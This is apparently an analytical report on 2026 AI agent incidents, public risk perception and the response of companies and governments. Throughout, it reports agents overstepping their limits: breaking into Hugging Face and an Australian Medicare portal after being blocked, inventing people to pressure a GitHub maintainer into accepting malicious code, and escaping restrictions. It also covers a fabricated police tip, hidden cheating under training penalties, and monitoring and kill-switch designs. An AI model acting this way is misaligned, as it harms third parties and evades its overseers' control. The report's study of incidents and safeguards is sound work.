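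The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. The absence of accidental war seemed to favour the Berkeley group, but Sagan found a long list of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at an intruder, probably a bear, that was climbing the fence, and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at a base in Wisconsin turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive towards the runway to stop them. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better, partly because organisations have reasons to hide their mistakes and so fail to learn from them. But either luck or good management could explain the absence of accidental war, so his evidence did not refute the Berkeley group.

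Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, applied Perrow's theory to AI in *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'* (2018). Maas argued that AI systems can be both complex and tightly coupled, so regulators should plan for accidents as well as try to prevent them. *Normal accidents, artificial life, and meaningful human control* qualified this by noting that language models were already complex but had little coupling to other systems until developers began connecting them to outside tools, a connection that agents have by definition.

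### Was July a normal accident?

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies Perrow's theory to the Hugging Face break-in, and much of the theory fits. The message board, the impossible tasks and a model trained to persist combined in a way that nobody had planned. OpenAI calls this a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". Events also moved quickly once the agents were inside Hugging Face, as in a tightly coupled system.

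The weeks before the break-in fit much less well. The first theft of internal data came sixty days after the first note on 12 May and two weeks after the June alert, which OpenAI's staff investigated without stopping the test. A reactor core stays hot long after shutdown, but OpenAI could have paused a test at any time and accepted a delay. Its monitors that read models' reasoning already covered many of its large training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not these tests. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), the security specialist Jake Williams calls the failure to add monitoring after the first compromise "nothing short of negligence".

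Perrow's theory does predict warnings that never reach the leaders, as Sagan might point out, but if that counts as support for the theory, so would almost any accident. A comparison with the UK's AI Security Institute is more informative. The institute also had a surprise in its tests that July, but contained it within about three days. It faced far fewer actions, so the two cases aren't equal, but they suggest that a surprise need not become a break-in lasting several days.

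I don't expect good management to prevent every surprise, since several testing organisations had them within months. But the July incident is much better evidence of poor management than of inevitability, because there were warnings and pausing would have caused little disruption.

The Foundation for American Innovation draws a different lesson from Perrow's theory, arguing that a society may reasonably accept some normal accidents because they can cost less than rebuilding a technology and they teach people how to respond. Its example is the Morris worm, a student's experiment that disabled about a tenth of the internet in 1988 and led to the first computer emergency response team. The argument is persuasive for accidents as mild as the one in July, in which the agents left long messages for investigators to read. It is much less persuasive for a criminal attack on a hospital, where the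 harm could be severe and the attackers will not publish their logs.

OpenAI has since adopted a rule much like the one on the flight deck. After the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In July the first stolen credentials from Hugging Face were on the message board after 26 minutes, so the rule might not have prevented that step. But a pause under the rule would have come more than 12 hours before the agents gained administrator access across several clusters.

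## What does the public understand, and how does that change the damage?

OpenAI's pause rule helps only if somebody receives an alert. Everyone outside the company learns of an incident days or months later, usually from the news, and then decides whether to change a password, sell an investment, demand a ban or do nothing. These decisions can add to the damage or help prevent the next incident, depending on what people know about AI and whom they trust.

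### Hearing about AI and knowing how it works

Nearly everyone in the United States has heard of AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. Some 48 per cent had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26 per cent in 2022, and only 3 per cent had heard nothing. Awareness is lower elsewhere, according to Pew's *How People Around the World View AI*. In spring 2025, the median share who had heard a lot was 34 per cent across 25 countries, and the share in Kenya was 12 per cent.

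Most US adults know what chatbots do, but far fewer know how they work. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) reanalysed an August 2025 poll of 2,301 US adults. Asked what chatbots do, 86 per cent chose the right answer, "write and answer questions with text". Asked what happens inside a chatbot as it responds, only 28 per cent chose the right answer, "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned", while 45 per cent thought it looked up the exact answer in a database. People picking at random from the four answers would have scored 25 per cent. Regular users scored 27 per cent, so using a chatbot seems to teach people very little about how it works.

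The question is a little unfair now that many chatbots search the web before answering. A fairer question was whether people knew that AI can make things up, and 51 per cent did. None of these questions concerned agents, and for security it would be more useful to know how many people realise that an agent may take steps nobody asked for.

People who have heard more about AI are not much less worried about it. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 39 per cent of those who had heard a lot expected AI to affect society badly over the next 20 years, compared with 41 per cent of those who had heard a little. Those who had heard a lot were more often optimistic (20 per cent against 13).

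Many people are both hopeful and worried about AI chatbots. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,002 UK adults. In it, 77 per cent agreed with "I feel enthusiastic about the possible benefits of AI chatbots" and 70 per cent agreed that they felt worried about the potential risks, so at least 47 per cent agreed with both. The survey probably overstates the country's enthusiasm, because its sample came from an online panel in which 93 per cent had used a chatbot, compared with 58 per cent in a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC.

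### Whom people trust

Americans rate hacking among the most likely harms from AI. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll from October 2026 in which 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. Fewer saw a high risk of many jobs disappearing (65 per cent) or of human extinction (33 per cent).

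General worry about AI hardly changed over the summer, despite the July break-in, so most Americans had apparently made up their minds before the incidents happened. In February, 63 per cent of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly. In an AP-NORC poll in October the figure was 64 per cent, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a September Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 US adults in which 39 per cent thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 per cent in August, but a change that small could easily be sampling error.

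They also distrust nearly everyone in charge. The table adds a CNN poll from June, reported by Good Morning America.

| Survey of US adults | Whom the question concerned | Little or no trust |
|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | The government, to regulate AI effectively | 67% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | Companies, to develop and use AI responsibly | about 60% |
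| CNN, June 2026 | Companies developing AI tools | 69% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Leaders of AI companies | 74% |

Survey results on trust in AI regulation depend considerably on wording. In March 2025, when Pew asked Americans whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, 47 per cent did not. When Pew asked how much confidence they had in the government to do it, 62 per cent had little or none in 2024, and 67 per cent in 2026. Distrust is unlikely to have fallen by 15 points and then risen by 20, so the wording probably explains much of the difference. Trust also varies widely between countries. In Pew's international survey, 89 per cent of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI, compared with 22 per cent of Greeks.

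Experts are much more hopeful than the public about what AI will do, but only a little more trusting of the people who oversee it. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. Among the experts, 56 per cent expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. Yet 53 per cent of the experts had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, compared with 62 per cent of the public. Sixty per cent of the experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those at companies. The experts had presented or published at AI conferences and chose to reply, and they may know little about security. Still, the results make it hard to argue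 that people distrust AI companies mainly because they don't understand AI.

### Why a small accident can alarm people more than a large one

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic compared how laypeople and experts ranked 30 activities and technologies by riskiness. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, ranked nuclear power first and X-rays twenty-second, while experts ranked nuclear power twentieth and X-rays seventh.

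The experts' rankings mostly followed the expected number of deaths a year. Other people also gave weight to dread and unfamiliarity, which a death count leaves out. Dread is strongest when a hazard seems uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and unfair to those it hurts. Unfamiliarity is greatest when a hazard is new, invisible or slow to show its effects.

An accident in a technology that scores high on both qualities has what Slovic called signal value. People treat it as a warning of worse to come, so its social consequences can far exceed its direct harm. A small accident at a reactor or a genetics laboratory can change a whole industry, while a train crash that kills many people may change little outside the victims' families, because people know roughly how trains fail.

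Statistics partly justify a stronger public reaction to accidents involving new technologies. When a railway network has had 1,000 derailments, people learn almost nothing about its danger from one more, since the total rises by 0.1 per cent. When a new technology has had two serious accidents, a third raises the total by half, and it is reasonable to revise the estimated danger upwards. AI agents are at this early stage, so it would have been reasonable for Americans to become more worried after the July break-in, even though the direct harm was small.

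### How news makes a risk larger or smaller

Signal value doesn't explain why some alarming events become famous while others are forgotten. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), by Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn, Slovic and five colleagues, addresses this by comparing news of a hazard to a radio signal that passes through a series of stations, such as scientists, reporters, government agencies, campaigners and friends. Each station can strengthen parts of the signal, weaken others and add its own interpretation.

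Kasperson and colleagues argued that information about a risk tends to affect people more when there is a lot of it, experts dispute it, the coverage is dramatic and it evokes something people already fear. People then act on it by selling, suing, protesting or moving away. These actions cause further harm, which spreads from the victims to the company, then to its industry and sometimes to unrelated technologies. The same process can also reduce public concern about a risk. Their examples were smoking and radon, a natural radioactive gas that collects in houses, which cause many deaths but little alarm.

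The anthropologist Steve Rayner objected that a radio metaphor assumes there is a true signal that society distorts. His objection is fair, since experts can be wrong too. A safer test is whether people's reactions matched the evidence available to them at the time.

### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island began on Wednesday 28 March 1979. The power company first told the public that the situation was under control, but later that day the state's lieutenant governor said it was more complex than the company had led officials to believe. On Friday, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission mistook a radiation reading taken directly above a vent for one taken outside the plant, and recommended an evacuation. The governor instead advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. That advice covered a few thousand people, but an estimated 144,000 left.

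That weekend, officials feared that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor might explode, until specialists worked out that it contained too little oxygen. Hundreds of reporters covered the dispute. *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a near-disaster at a nuclear plant, had opened in cinemas 12 days before the accident. All four conditions for amplification were therefore present.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island exposed the two million people in the area to an average radiation dose of about a sixth of that from a chest X-ray. A presidential commission concluded that the main effect on health was mental distress. But the clean-up took 14 years and cost about $1 billion, and the plant's undamaged reactor stayed shut until 1985. Regulators imposed expensive new rules on every American plant. Slovic judged that no other accident in the country's history had been so costly to society.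 The accident was not the only cause of nuclear power's decline, though, because US orders for new reactors had already collapsed in the mid-1970s.

Few people outside the industry had noticed an almost identical event 18 months earlier. In September 1977 the same type of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, so nothing melted. An engineer at the company that built both reactors urged it to send operators clearer instructions, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. If it had, the 1979 accident would probably have been a minor fault that few people remember.

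Those 18 months of inattention arguably did more harm than the panic. The public alarm also led the industry, after 1979, to retrain its operators and set up an institute to share lessons between plants.

### Overreaction and underreaction to AI

People make the same two errors with AI, sometimes both at once. In a study by the University of Melbourne and the accountancy firm KPMG, only 46 per cent of people were willing to trust AI systems, yet 66 per cent relied on AI's output without checking its accuracy, according to The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper. Some 56 per cent had made mistakes in their work because of AI. The study, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries. The survey ended in January 2025, before agents were common, but somebody who doesn't check a chatbot's summary probably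 won't check which files an agent has opened either.

Misplaced blame can also lead people to overreact to AI and neglect the weakness that let the attackers in. Suppose criminals use an AI agent and a stolen password to copy a clinic's patient records. If patients conclude that AI is unstoppable, they may call for a ban on AI and never ask why a password was enough to get in. The clinic then has little reason to add a second sign-in check, the protection that the South Korean financial companies lacked.

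In Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, while 33 per cent were more concerned about autonomous agents. On this point at least, the public's judgement fits the record quite well, because criminals using AI caused more confirmed damage in 2026 than stray test agents did.

The same survey found that 30 per cent wanted developers to stop building powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. An opinion poll can't establish whether this is an overreaction, because that depends on how dangerous the systems are.

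### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps online messages private and proves who sent them. On Saturday 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms. They said the weaknesses had always existed and were not an immediate threat to the public. The Block's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their AI models found weaknesses in internet cryptography* (2026) reports that three US agencies also saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

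Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, depends on cryptography more directly than most assets. Each owner has a secret number called a private key, and a public key derived from it. Spending a coin requires a signature that only the private key can produce. Anyone who could work out private keys from public ones could take other people's coins, and no bank would refund the loss.

The price had been falling since Wednesday 2 December. That day the National Security Agency (NSA), which sets security rules for the US government's most sensitive networks, urged the owners of those networks to replace older cryptography immediately, citing discoveries by AI companies.

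| Date | Event | Bitcoin price |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December | Markets react to the NSA's warning | Below $52,000 |
| 4 December | Selling continues | Below $49,000 |
| 5 December | The two companies publish their statement | About $41,000 at the lowest, then $43,560 |

The drop from $52,000 to $43,560 is about 16 per cent. With some 20 million coins in existence, it cut their total market value by roughly $170 billion, although nobody has reported a theft that used the weaknesses. A fall in market value is not the same as money destroyed, because buyers now pay less for the coins, but people who had to sell that week lost money.

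Bitcoin was also falling before any of this. Hindustan Times' *AI Cryptography Breakthroughs Spark Fears of a Bitcoin Doomsday* describes a slump of several months that had already taken the price more than 50 per cent below its record, and a week of rumours about a breakthrough at Anthropic. By Friday afternoon, before the companies' statement, 44 per cent of the fall from $52,000 had happened.

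### How much of the fall was a misunderstanding?

LB.ua's *Криптовалюти дешевшають після попереджень АНБ США про ризики шифрування* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, notes that the NSA listed elliptic-curve algorithms, the kind Bitcoin uses, among those to replace. A reader could easily take this as confirmation that AI had broken them. But the NSA had announced in 2015 that it planned to replace them because a future quantum computer (a machine that uses quantum physics to do some calculations much faster) could break them.

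The public could also confuse these findings with a second set. On Monday of the same week, Anthropic had published weaknesses in a technique meant to withstand quantum computers. On Saturday, the companies had to explain that the two discoveries were unrelated.

Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, reassured customers that there was no public evidence that a quantum computer could break Bitcoin's signatures. This could mislead people, because the new weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and an attacker might not need a quantum computer to exploit them.

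An investor who understood all of this could still have sold, because "no immediate threat" describes the next few months, while the price of a coin depends on whether its signatures will hold for years. Dnews' *OpenAI και Anthropic προειδοποιούν*, which carries a Greek translation of the statement, reports that the companies' remedy is to move faster to newer standards based on different mathematics. Those standards replace public-key algorithms from essentially two families, one of which is elliptic curves. The companies also moved up their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027, which suggests they took the problem seriously.

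A rough calculation shows what a well-informed seller might have believed. Suppose there is a one in two chance that the weaknesses affect elliptic curves, and that Bitcoin would lose 90 per cent of its value if thieves could exploit them before its users switched to safer signatures. The reasonable fall in price is then

1/2 × (chance of a usable attack before the switch) × 90 per cent.

If the chance of a usable attack in time is one in ten, the reasonable fall is 4.5 per cent, a little over a quarter of the actual 16 per cent. If the chance is slightly more than one in three, the formula accounts for the whole fall. Outsiders could not tell which probability was closer to the truth because the companies had withheld the information needed to judge. Bitcoin's developers also can't switch to new signatures quickly. Nine of them said that week that they hoped to *draft* proposals by the end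 of January.

So between about a quarter and all of the fall was a reasonable response to missing information, and any remainder could be due to misunderstanding, the existing slump or fear that others would sell. Owners can have that fear without misunderstanding anything, because even those who are sure the cryptography is sound do better to sell before others who doubt it. If the companies eventually name the algorithms, and elliptic curves are not among them, the size of any rebound will give a better estimate.

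The firms that hold coins for customers responded sensibly. Most newer Bitcoin addresses contain only a scrambled digest of the public key, and the key itself becomes visible when the owner spends from the address. An attacker who needs the public key can't target coins whose key has never appeared. Binance therefore began moving its reserves to fresh addresses, and River, a Bitcoin services firm, moved about 32,231 coins worth some $1.4 billion. Both firms could take this precaution without knowing which algorithm was weak.

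### Is the public the problem?

Many scholars of risk reject the idea that public alarm comes mainly from ignorance. The sociologist Brian Wynne studied sheep farmers in north-west England after fallout from the Chernobyl accident reached their hills in 1986. Officials restricted sheep sales and said the contamination would pass in about three weeks. Some restrictions lasted until 2012. The farmers came to distrust the scientists, with good reason.

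On this view, what companies withhold does more damage than what the public fails to learn. The December case strongly supports this, because an outside cryptographer with decades of experience could hardly tell better than a hairdresser with some savings in Bitcoin which algorithm was weak. Secrecy, in Burrell's sense, had made expertise nearly useless. Similarly, people who believed Anthropic's first account of its test incidents in July were wrong because the account was wrong. At Davis-Besse, the industry and its regulator knew about the stuck valve, but people living near similar plants did not.

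Openness would not have solved everything, though. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) named the algorithms concerned, explained the attacks and stated that they did not affect any systems in use, but cryptocurrency investors were still alarmed, according to Hindustan Times. The objection also doesn't cover careless use. Chatbot makers have warned for years that their products make mistakes, yet about half of Americans still don't know that AI can make things up.

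The companies had a serious reason to stay silent in December, because details could have helped attackers before anyone had replaced the old algorithms. Even saying which algorithms were safe would have narrowed the search for the weak one. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI*, a Czech report, cites Axios's description of the dilemma as how to warn the public without causing panic or helping people who would misuse AI.

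But the companies also withheld the timeline of their findings. They could have said when they would publish the names, or whether an attack would cost a thousand dollars or a billion. Neither detail would have shown an attacker how to carry one out, and Bitcoin owners would have had better information than rumour.

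## How have companies and governments responded?

Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves what to tell the public in December, and AI companies have had much the same freedom after break-ins. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and OpenAI told the government 84 days later. In July AI agents misbehaved on the open internet during a British government test, and the testers published a report one week after noticing.

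### The Medicare statistics portal

In an internal test, OpenAI gave an agent the task of finding figures on Australian spending on medicines. The agent requested data from a website of statistics about Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme, which a government agency called Services Australia runs. The website blocked some of the requests, so the agent looked for other ways to get the data, and on 18 June it broke in and gained enough access to write files to the server, according to Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*.

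The agent opened non-public files, but officials found no evidence that it had reached personal information or other parts of the agency's network. It may also have affected the websites of three other public bodies, as White reported in *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach*. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" and the intrusion "completely unacceptable".

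OpenAI noticed the break-in on 11 August, 54 days after it happened. It told the Australian government 30 days later, on 10 September, by emailing a general public inbox at Services Australia. The company could easily have reached somebody senior. Stone points out that it had about 75 employees in Australia and a lobbying firm with four registered lobbyists. Marles had met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a week before the email arrived, and says he does not know what Altman knew at the time.

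The government was not especially quick either. Services Australia took four days to investigate the break-in and report it to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber agency, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*. The public found out on 24 September, 98 days after the break-in.

The delay mattered because an intruder who can write files to a server can leave harmful files behind, and for 84 days nobody at the agency knew to check. Evidence can also be lost in that time. An organisation that deletes its logs after 60 days, for example, would have lost the records of 18 June on 17 August. A warning on the day OpenAI noticed would have come in time to save them, but the actual warning came too late.

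OpenAI was reviewing its agents' past activity that summer after the Hugging Face break-in, and Altman has spoken of petabytes of logs. That workload partly excuses the 54 days. It is a weaker excuse for the 30 days that followed, since a company can send a two-line warning before it finishes investigating.

### The AI Security Institute's test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which seven models tried to solve a challenge on simulated networks. AISI had switched off the hacking filters, as OpenAI did for its July test, and had deliberately given the models internet access.

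In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent did something on the live internet that went beyond the exercise and affected, or tried to affect, real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the remaining two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs combined. Nine in 43 is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 misbehaves, because the runs were not independent. One agent left messages and accounts online for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

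In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the change, but the maintainer refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were careful.

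AISI had set up some runs wrongly, so the agent believed the challenge had no legitimate solution, much like the impossible tasks in OpenAI's test. This can't be the whole explanation, because in other runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly and still went outside it. AISI also had not told the agents to stay away from real people, an instruction nobody had thought necessary with earlier models.

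On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes, and within an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. AISI then told GitHub, which suspended the agent's account and helped warn the users the agent had contacted, according to Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)*.

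Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI "caught it and stopped it quickly", as quoted in The Indian Express' *After incidents involving AI agents*. That is fair for the last hour, but the behaviour had already run for up to three days. The alert came from general network monitoring, not from monitoring designed for the test, so a less conspicuous agent might have carried on until the exercise ended.

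### Comparing the clocks

| Case | Operator's detection time | Containment time | Operator's notification time | First harmful action to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, June | 54 days | Not published | 30 days | 98 days |
| Hugging Face, July | About 8 days | About 58 hours | About 1 day | 5 days (Hugging Face), 10 days (OpenAI) |
| AISI test, July | Up to 3 days | Up to 3 days | Under 7 days | Up to 10 days |

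The operator is whoever was running the agents. In the Hugging Face case, the victim contained the incident by locking the agents out before OpenAI detected it.

AISI took about 73 hours to contain the agents, and about 72 of those hours passed before the alert. A faster response to the alert would have saved at most about an hour, whereas monitoring that flagged the first unsanctioned action could have saved nearly all of that time. AISI is now introducing real-time monitoring of each test that can block actions.

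The detection times are not quite comparable, because AISI was watching a test in progress and OpenAI was looking back through old records. The notification times are a fairer comparison, since they are counted from when the operator already knows about the incident.

### What companies disclose

Manifold Security, which sells security for AI systems, keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which agents did harmful things that their operators had not intended. On 30 October, it contained 59 incidents dating from July 2025 to September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from an agent's first action in the incident to public disclosure was 70 days. The root cause was fully disclosed for only 24 per cent of the incidents (about 14), and the exact model and version for 12 per cent (about seven).

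The ledger can't include incidents that companies have kept secret, so 70 days is probably too low for incidents in general. It includes September incidents only if they were disclosed within about two months. But after July, the search through old records turned up many cases from months earlier, and those long delays may not recur. The ledger is therefore decent evidence that disclosure was slow in this period, but weak evidence of how slow it will be next year.

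The missing root causes probably matter more than the delay in informing the public. A developer that learns another company's agent got out because of a misconfigured internet connection can check its own connections right away, but it doesn't know what to check if it learns only that an agent got out. Early explanations can be wrong, as Anthropic's first account of its July incidents was, so it makes sense to publish a preliminary cause and correct it later if necessary.

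Software companies often delay announcing a flaw for good reasons. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, normally gives the maker 90 days to repair one before publishing it, so that criminals don't learn of it first. But the owner of a website that an agent has already entered needs to know at once, and a company can tell the owner privately without alerting criminals.

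Counts of these incidents vary widely. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an article by an executive at the security firm Mitiga, says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 between July and October, while the executive counts more than 80. About half the incidents reached an outside party. In one, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a fabricated tip that went undetected for 72 days.

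OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). It has also published a framework for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that a model's developers did not intend. Stone gives OpenAI some credit for this but wants disclosure to be a legal duty. A company can follow a voluntary framework fully and still choose when to disclose and to whom. OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament in October that notifying victims was currently at their discretion and that they would welcome a law, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

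Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a proposal by more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, under which members would disclose certain agent incidents and keep detailed records of them. This would help supply the missing root causes, provided the companies running the riskiest tests join.

### Ten voluntary practices

On 16 October the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the most detailed official guidance so far. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies use the term "super intelligence" for what most people would call AI.

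The agencies' central term is "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. If an attacker tricks an agent into doing harm, the agencies count the action as instructed, so it falls outside the definition. The three cases in the table above are control incidents, but the 2025 espionage campaign is not, because people directed the AI. The term also covers some events that are not security incidents, such as an agent making an unauthorised payment without breaking into anything.

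The ten practices fall into five stages, and for each stage there was a failure in 2026 that the practices might have prevented or shortened.

| Stage | Practices | A failure in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; staff readiness | OpenAI's agents turned a shared software service into a message board |
| Detect | Monitoring; protecting the monitors | AISI had no monitoring built to watch its test |
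| Respond | Keeping evidence; shutting activity down | OpenAI's test ran for another week after the alert of 27 June |
| Recover | Checking containment before restarting | OpenAI's agents were back on the internet within hours of the restart on 7 July |
| Report | Telling affected parties, government and the public | The Medicare warning took 84 days |

The agencies advise developers to check, before restarting, that the new controls would have caught the old incident, for example by replaying it. OpenAI repaired its package service in early July, but a replay of the agents' June behaviour might have shown that they would look for another way out. The agencies also want investigators to have people verify the key facts and to cross-check with models from outside the family involved in the incident. Anthropic used Claude to search for misbehaviour by Claude models, which is the arrangement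 this advice is meant to avoid.

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises another piece of advice, called training-safe recovery. When an incident happens during training, the developer should not repair the model in a way that reinforces the bad behaviour or makes it harder to spot. For example, if a developer penalises a model each time its written reasoning mentions cheating, the model may stop mentioning it but keep cheating, and the developer would lose its best warning.

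The practices are voluntary, but National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark because courts, insurers and customers need a standard for judging whether a developer took reasonable care. That seems likely, since few other documents are as detailed and three government agencies support these practices.

The Mitiga executive objects that the guidance is for developers and leaves out the victims, who weren't training or testing an agent when one reached them. The objection is partly right. Under the guidance, developers should notify the parties whose systems an agent compromised and share timelines and transcripts with them, but it offers website owners little on what to do next. The executive suggests keeping logs long enough and storing them where an agent can't change them. An organisation that kept logs for 90 days would still have had its records after 84 days, as in the Medicare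 case, but not after the roughly four months Google took to confirm its May break-ins.

### How OpenAI stops its models

OpenAI first responded to the July break-in by suspending models in its research systems wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. In August it paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, and its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) also attributes the pause to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability OpenAI classes as critical.

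A pause gives people time to fix problems. OpenAI isolated its test environments more strictly, removed shared services that might be vulnerable and extended its monitoring. It estimates that the monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it covers.

In September an OpenAI research model found a gap in its restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the monitoring caught this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether it was supposed to stop. Someone shut it down manually about two and a half hours later. OpenAI paused its most capable models again and resumed training on 1 October without internet access, according to The Insider's Russian news report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая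 за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for halting its research models. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Every research job gets an identification number. When a job requests output from a model, it sends the number to the software that runs the model, and that software checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission. If somebody has ordered a stop, the model produces nothing more for that job. If Control Room breaks down, the software refuses every job.

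The design is sensible because it works even if the job doesn't respond to a stop command. The job's program may keep running, but the agent can't choose another step without its model. A stop can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly reuses recent permissions instead of checking each time.

The 35 seconds start only when the order to stop arrives. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and its pause rule allows staff another 30 minutes. If both steps take the full time allowed, the agent runs for an hour and 35 seconds, so cutting the halt time to zero, as OpenAI hopes to, would shorten the run by about 1 per cent. At the rate recorded in the July attack, an agent or group of agents would take about 163 actions in that hour and one or two more in the 35 seconds. The speed of the halt matters much more when a monitor can order the stop itself,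 as OpenAI's training monitors now can.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published how often it has used the kill switch, how many stops were false alarms, or the results of any independent test.

### A comparison with stock exchanges

After the crash of October 1987, US stock exchanges introduced circuit breakers, which automatically suspend trading when prices fall too far. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls by 7 per cent, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. The halts are meant to give people time to find out what is happening before they sell.

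Very short halts can work. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed within minutes, partly because automated trading programs were selling to one another. An automatic safeguard paused trading in a major futures contract for five seconds. A joint report by the two US market regulators found that the contract's price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. But many individual shares kept falling, because the pause did not cover them. Control Room has the same limit, since it covers OpenAI's research systems but not other companies' models or models that criminals download.

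A badly chosen trigger can make things worse. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide breaker that closed trading for the day after a fall of 7 per cent. It closed the market twice in its first four days, and many observers thought investors were rushing to sell before trading stopped. Regulators then suspended it. If oversensitive AI monitors keep stopping researchers' computing jobs for no reason, the researchers will ask for exemptions.

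The comparison is weakest at the trigger. Everybody can see a fall of 7 per cent, but it is often hard to judge whether an agent in a hacking test has gone too far. In June and again in September, people at OpenAI had the alert but were unsure how to respond.

Stopping a model also does not end harm that continues without it. In Anthropic's most serious case, 15 real systems installed harmful software that a model had published, and stopping the model would not have removed the software. Stopping a model is no help either if nobody notices the problem in time. The agent that entered the Medicare portal had presumably finished its task weeks before OpenAI found out.

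For these reasons, OpenAI does not rely on halting alone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection and a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. OpenAI also cuts off internet access and has teams of its strongest models keep trying to escape. AISI will allow some internet access because hacking tests are less realistic without it, but it will limit which parts of the internet agents can reach and require a reason for any access.

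### What Australia plans

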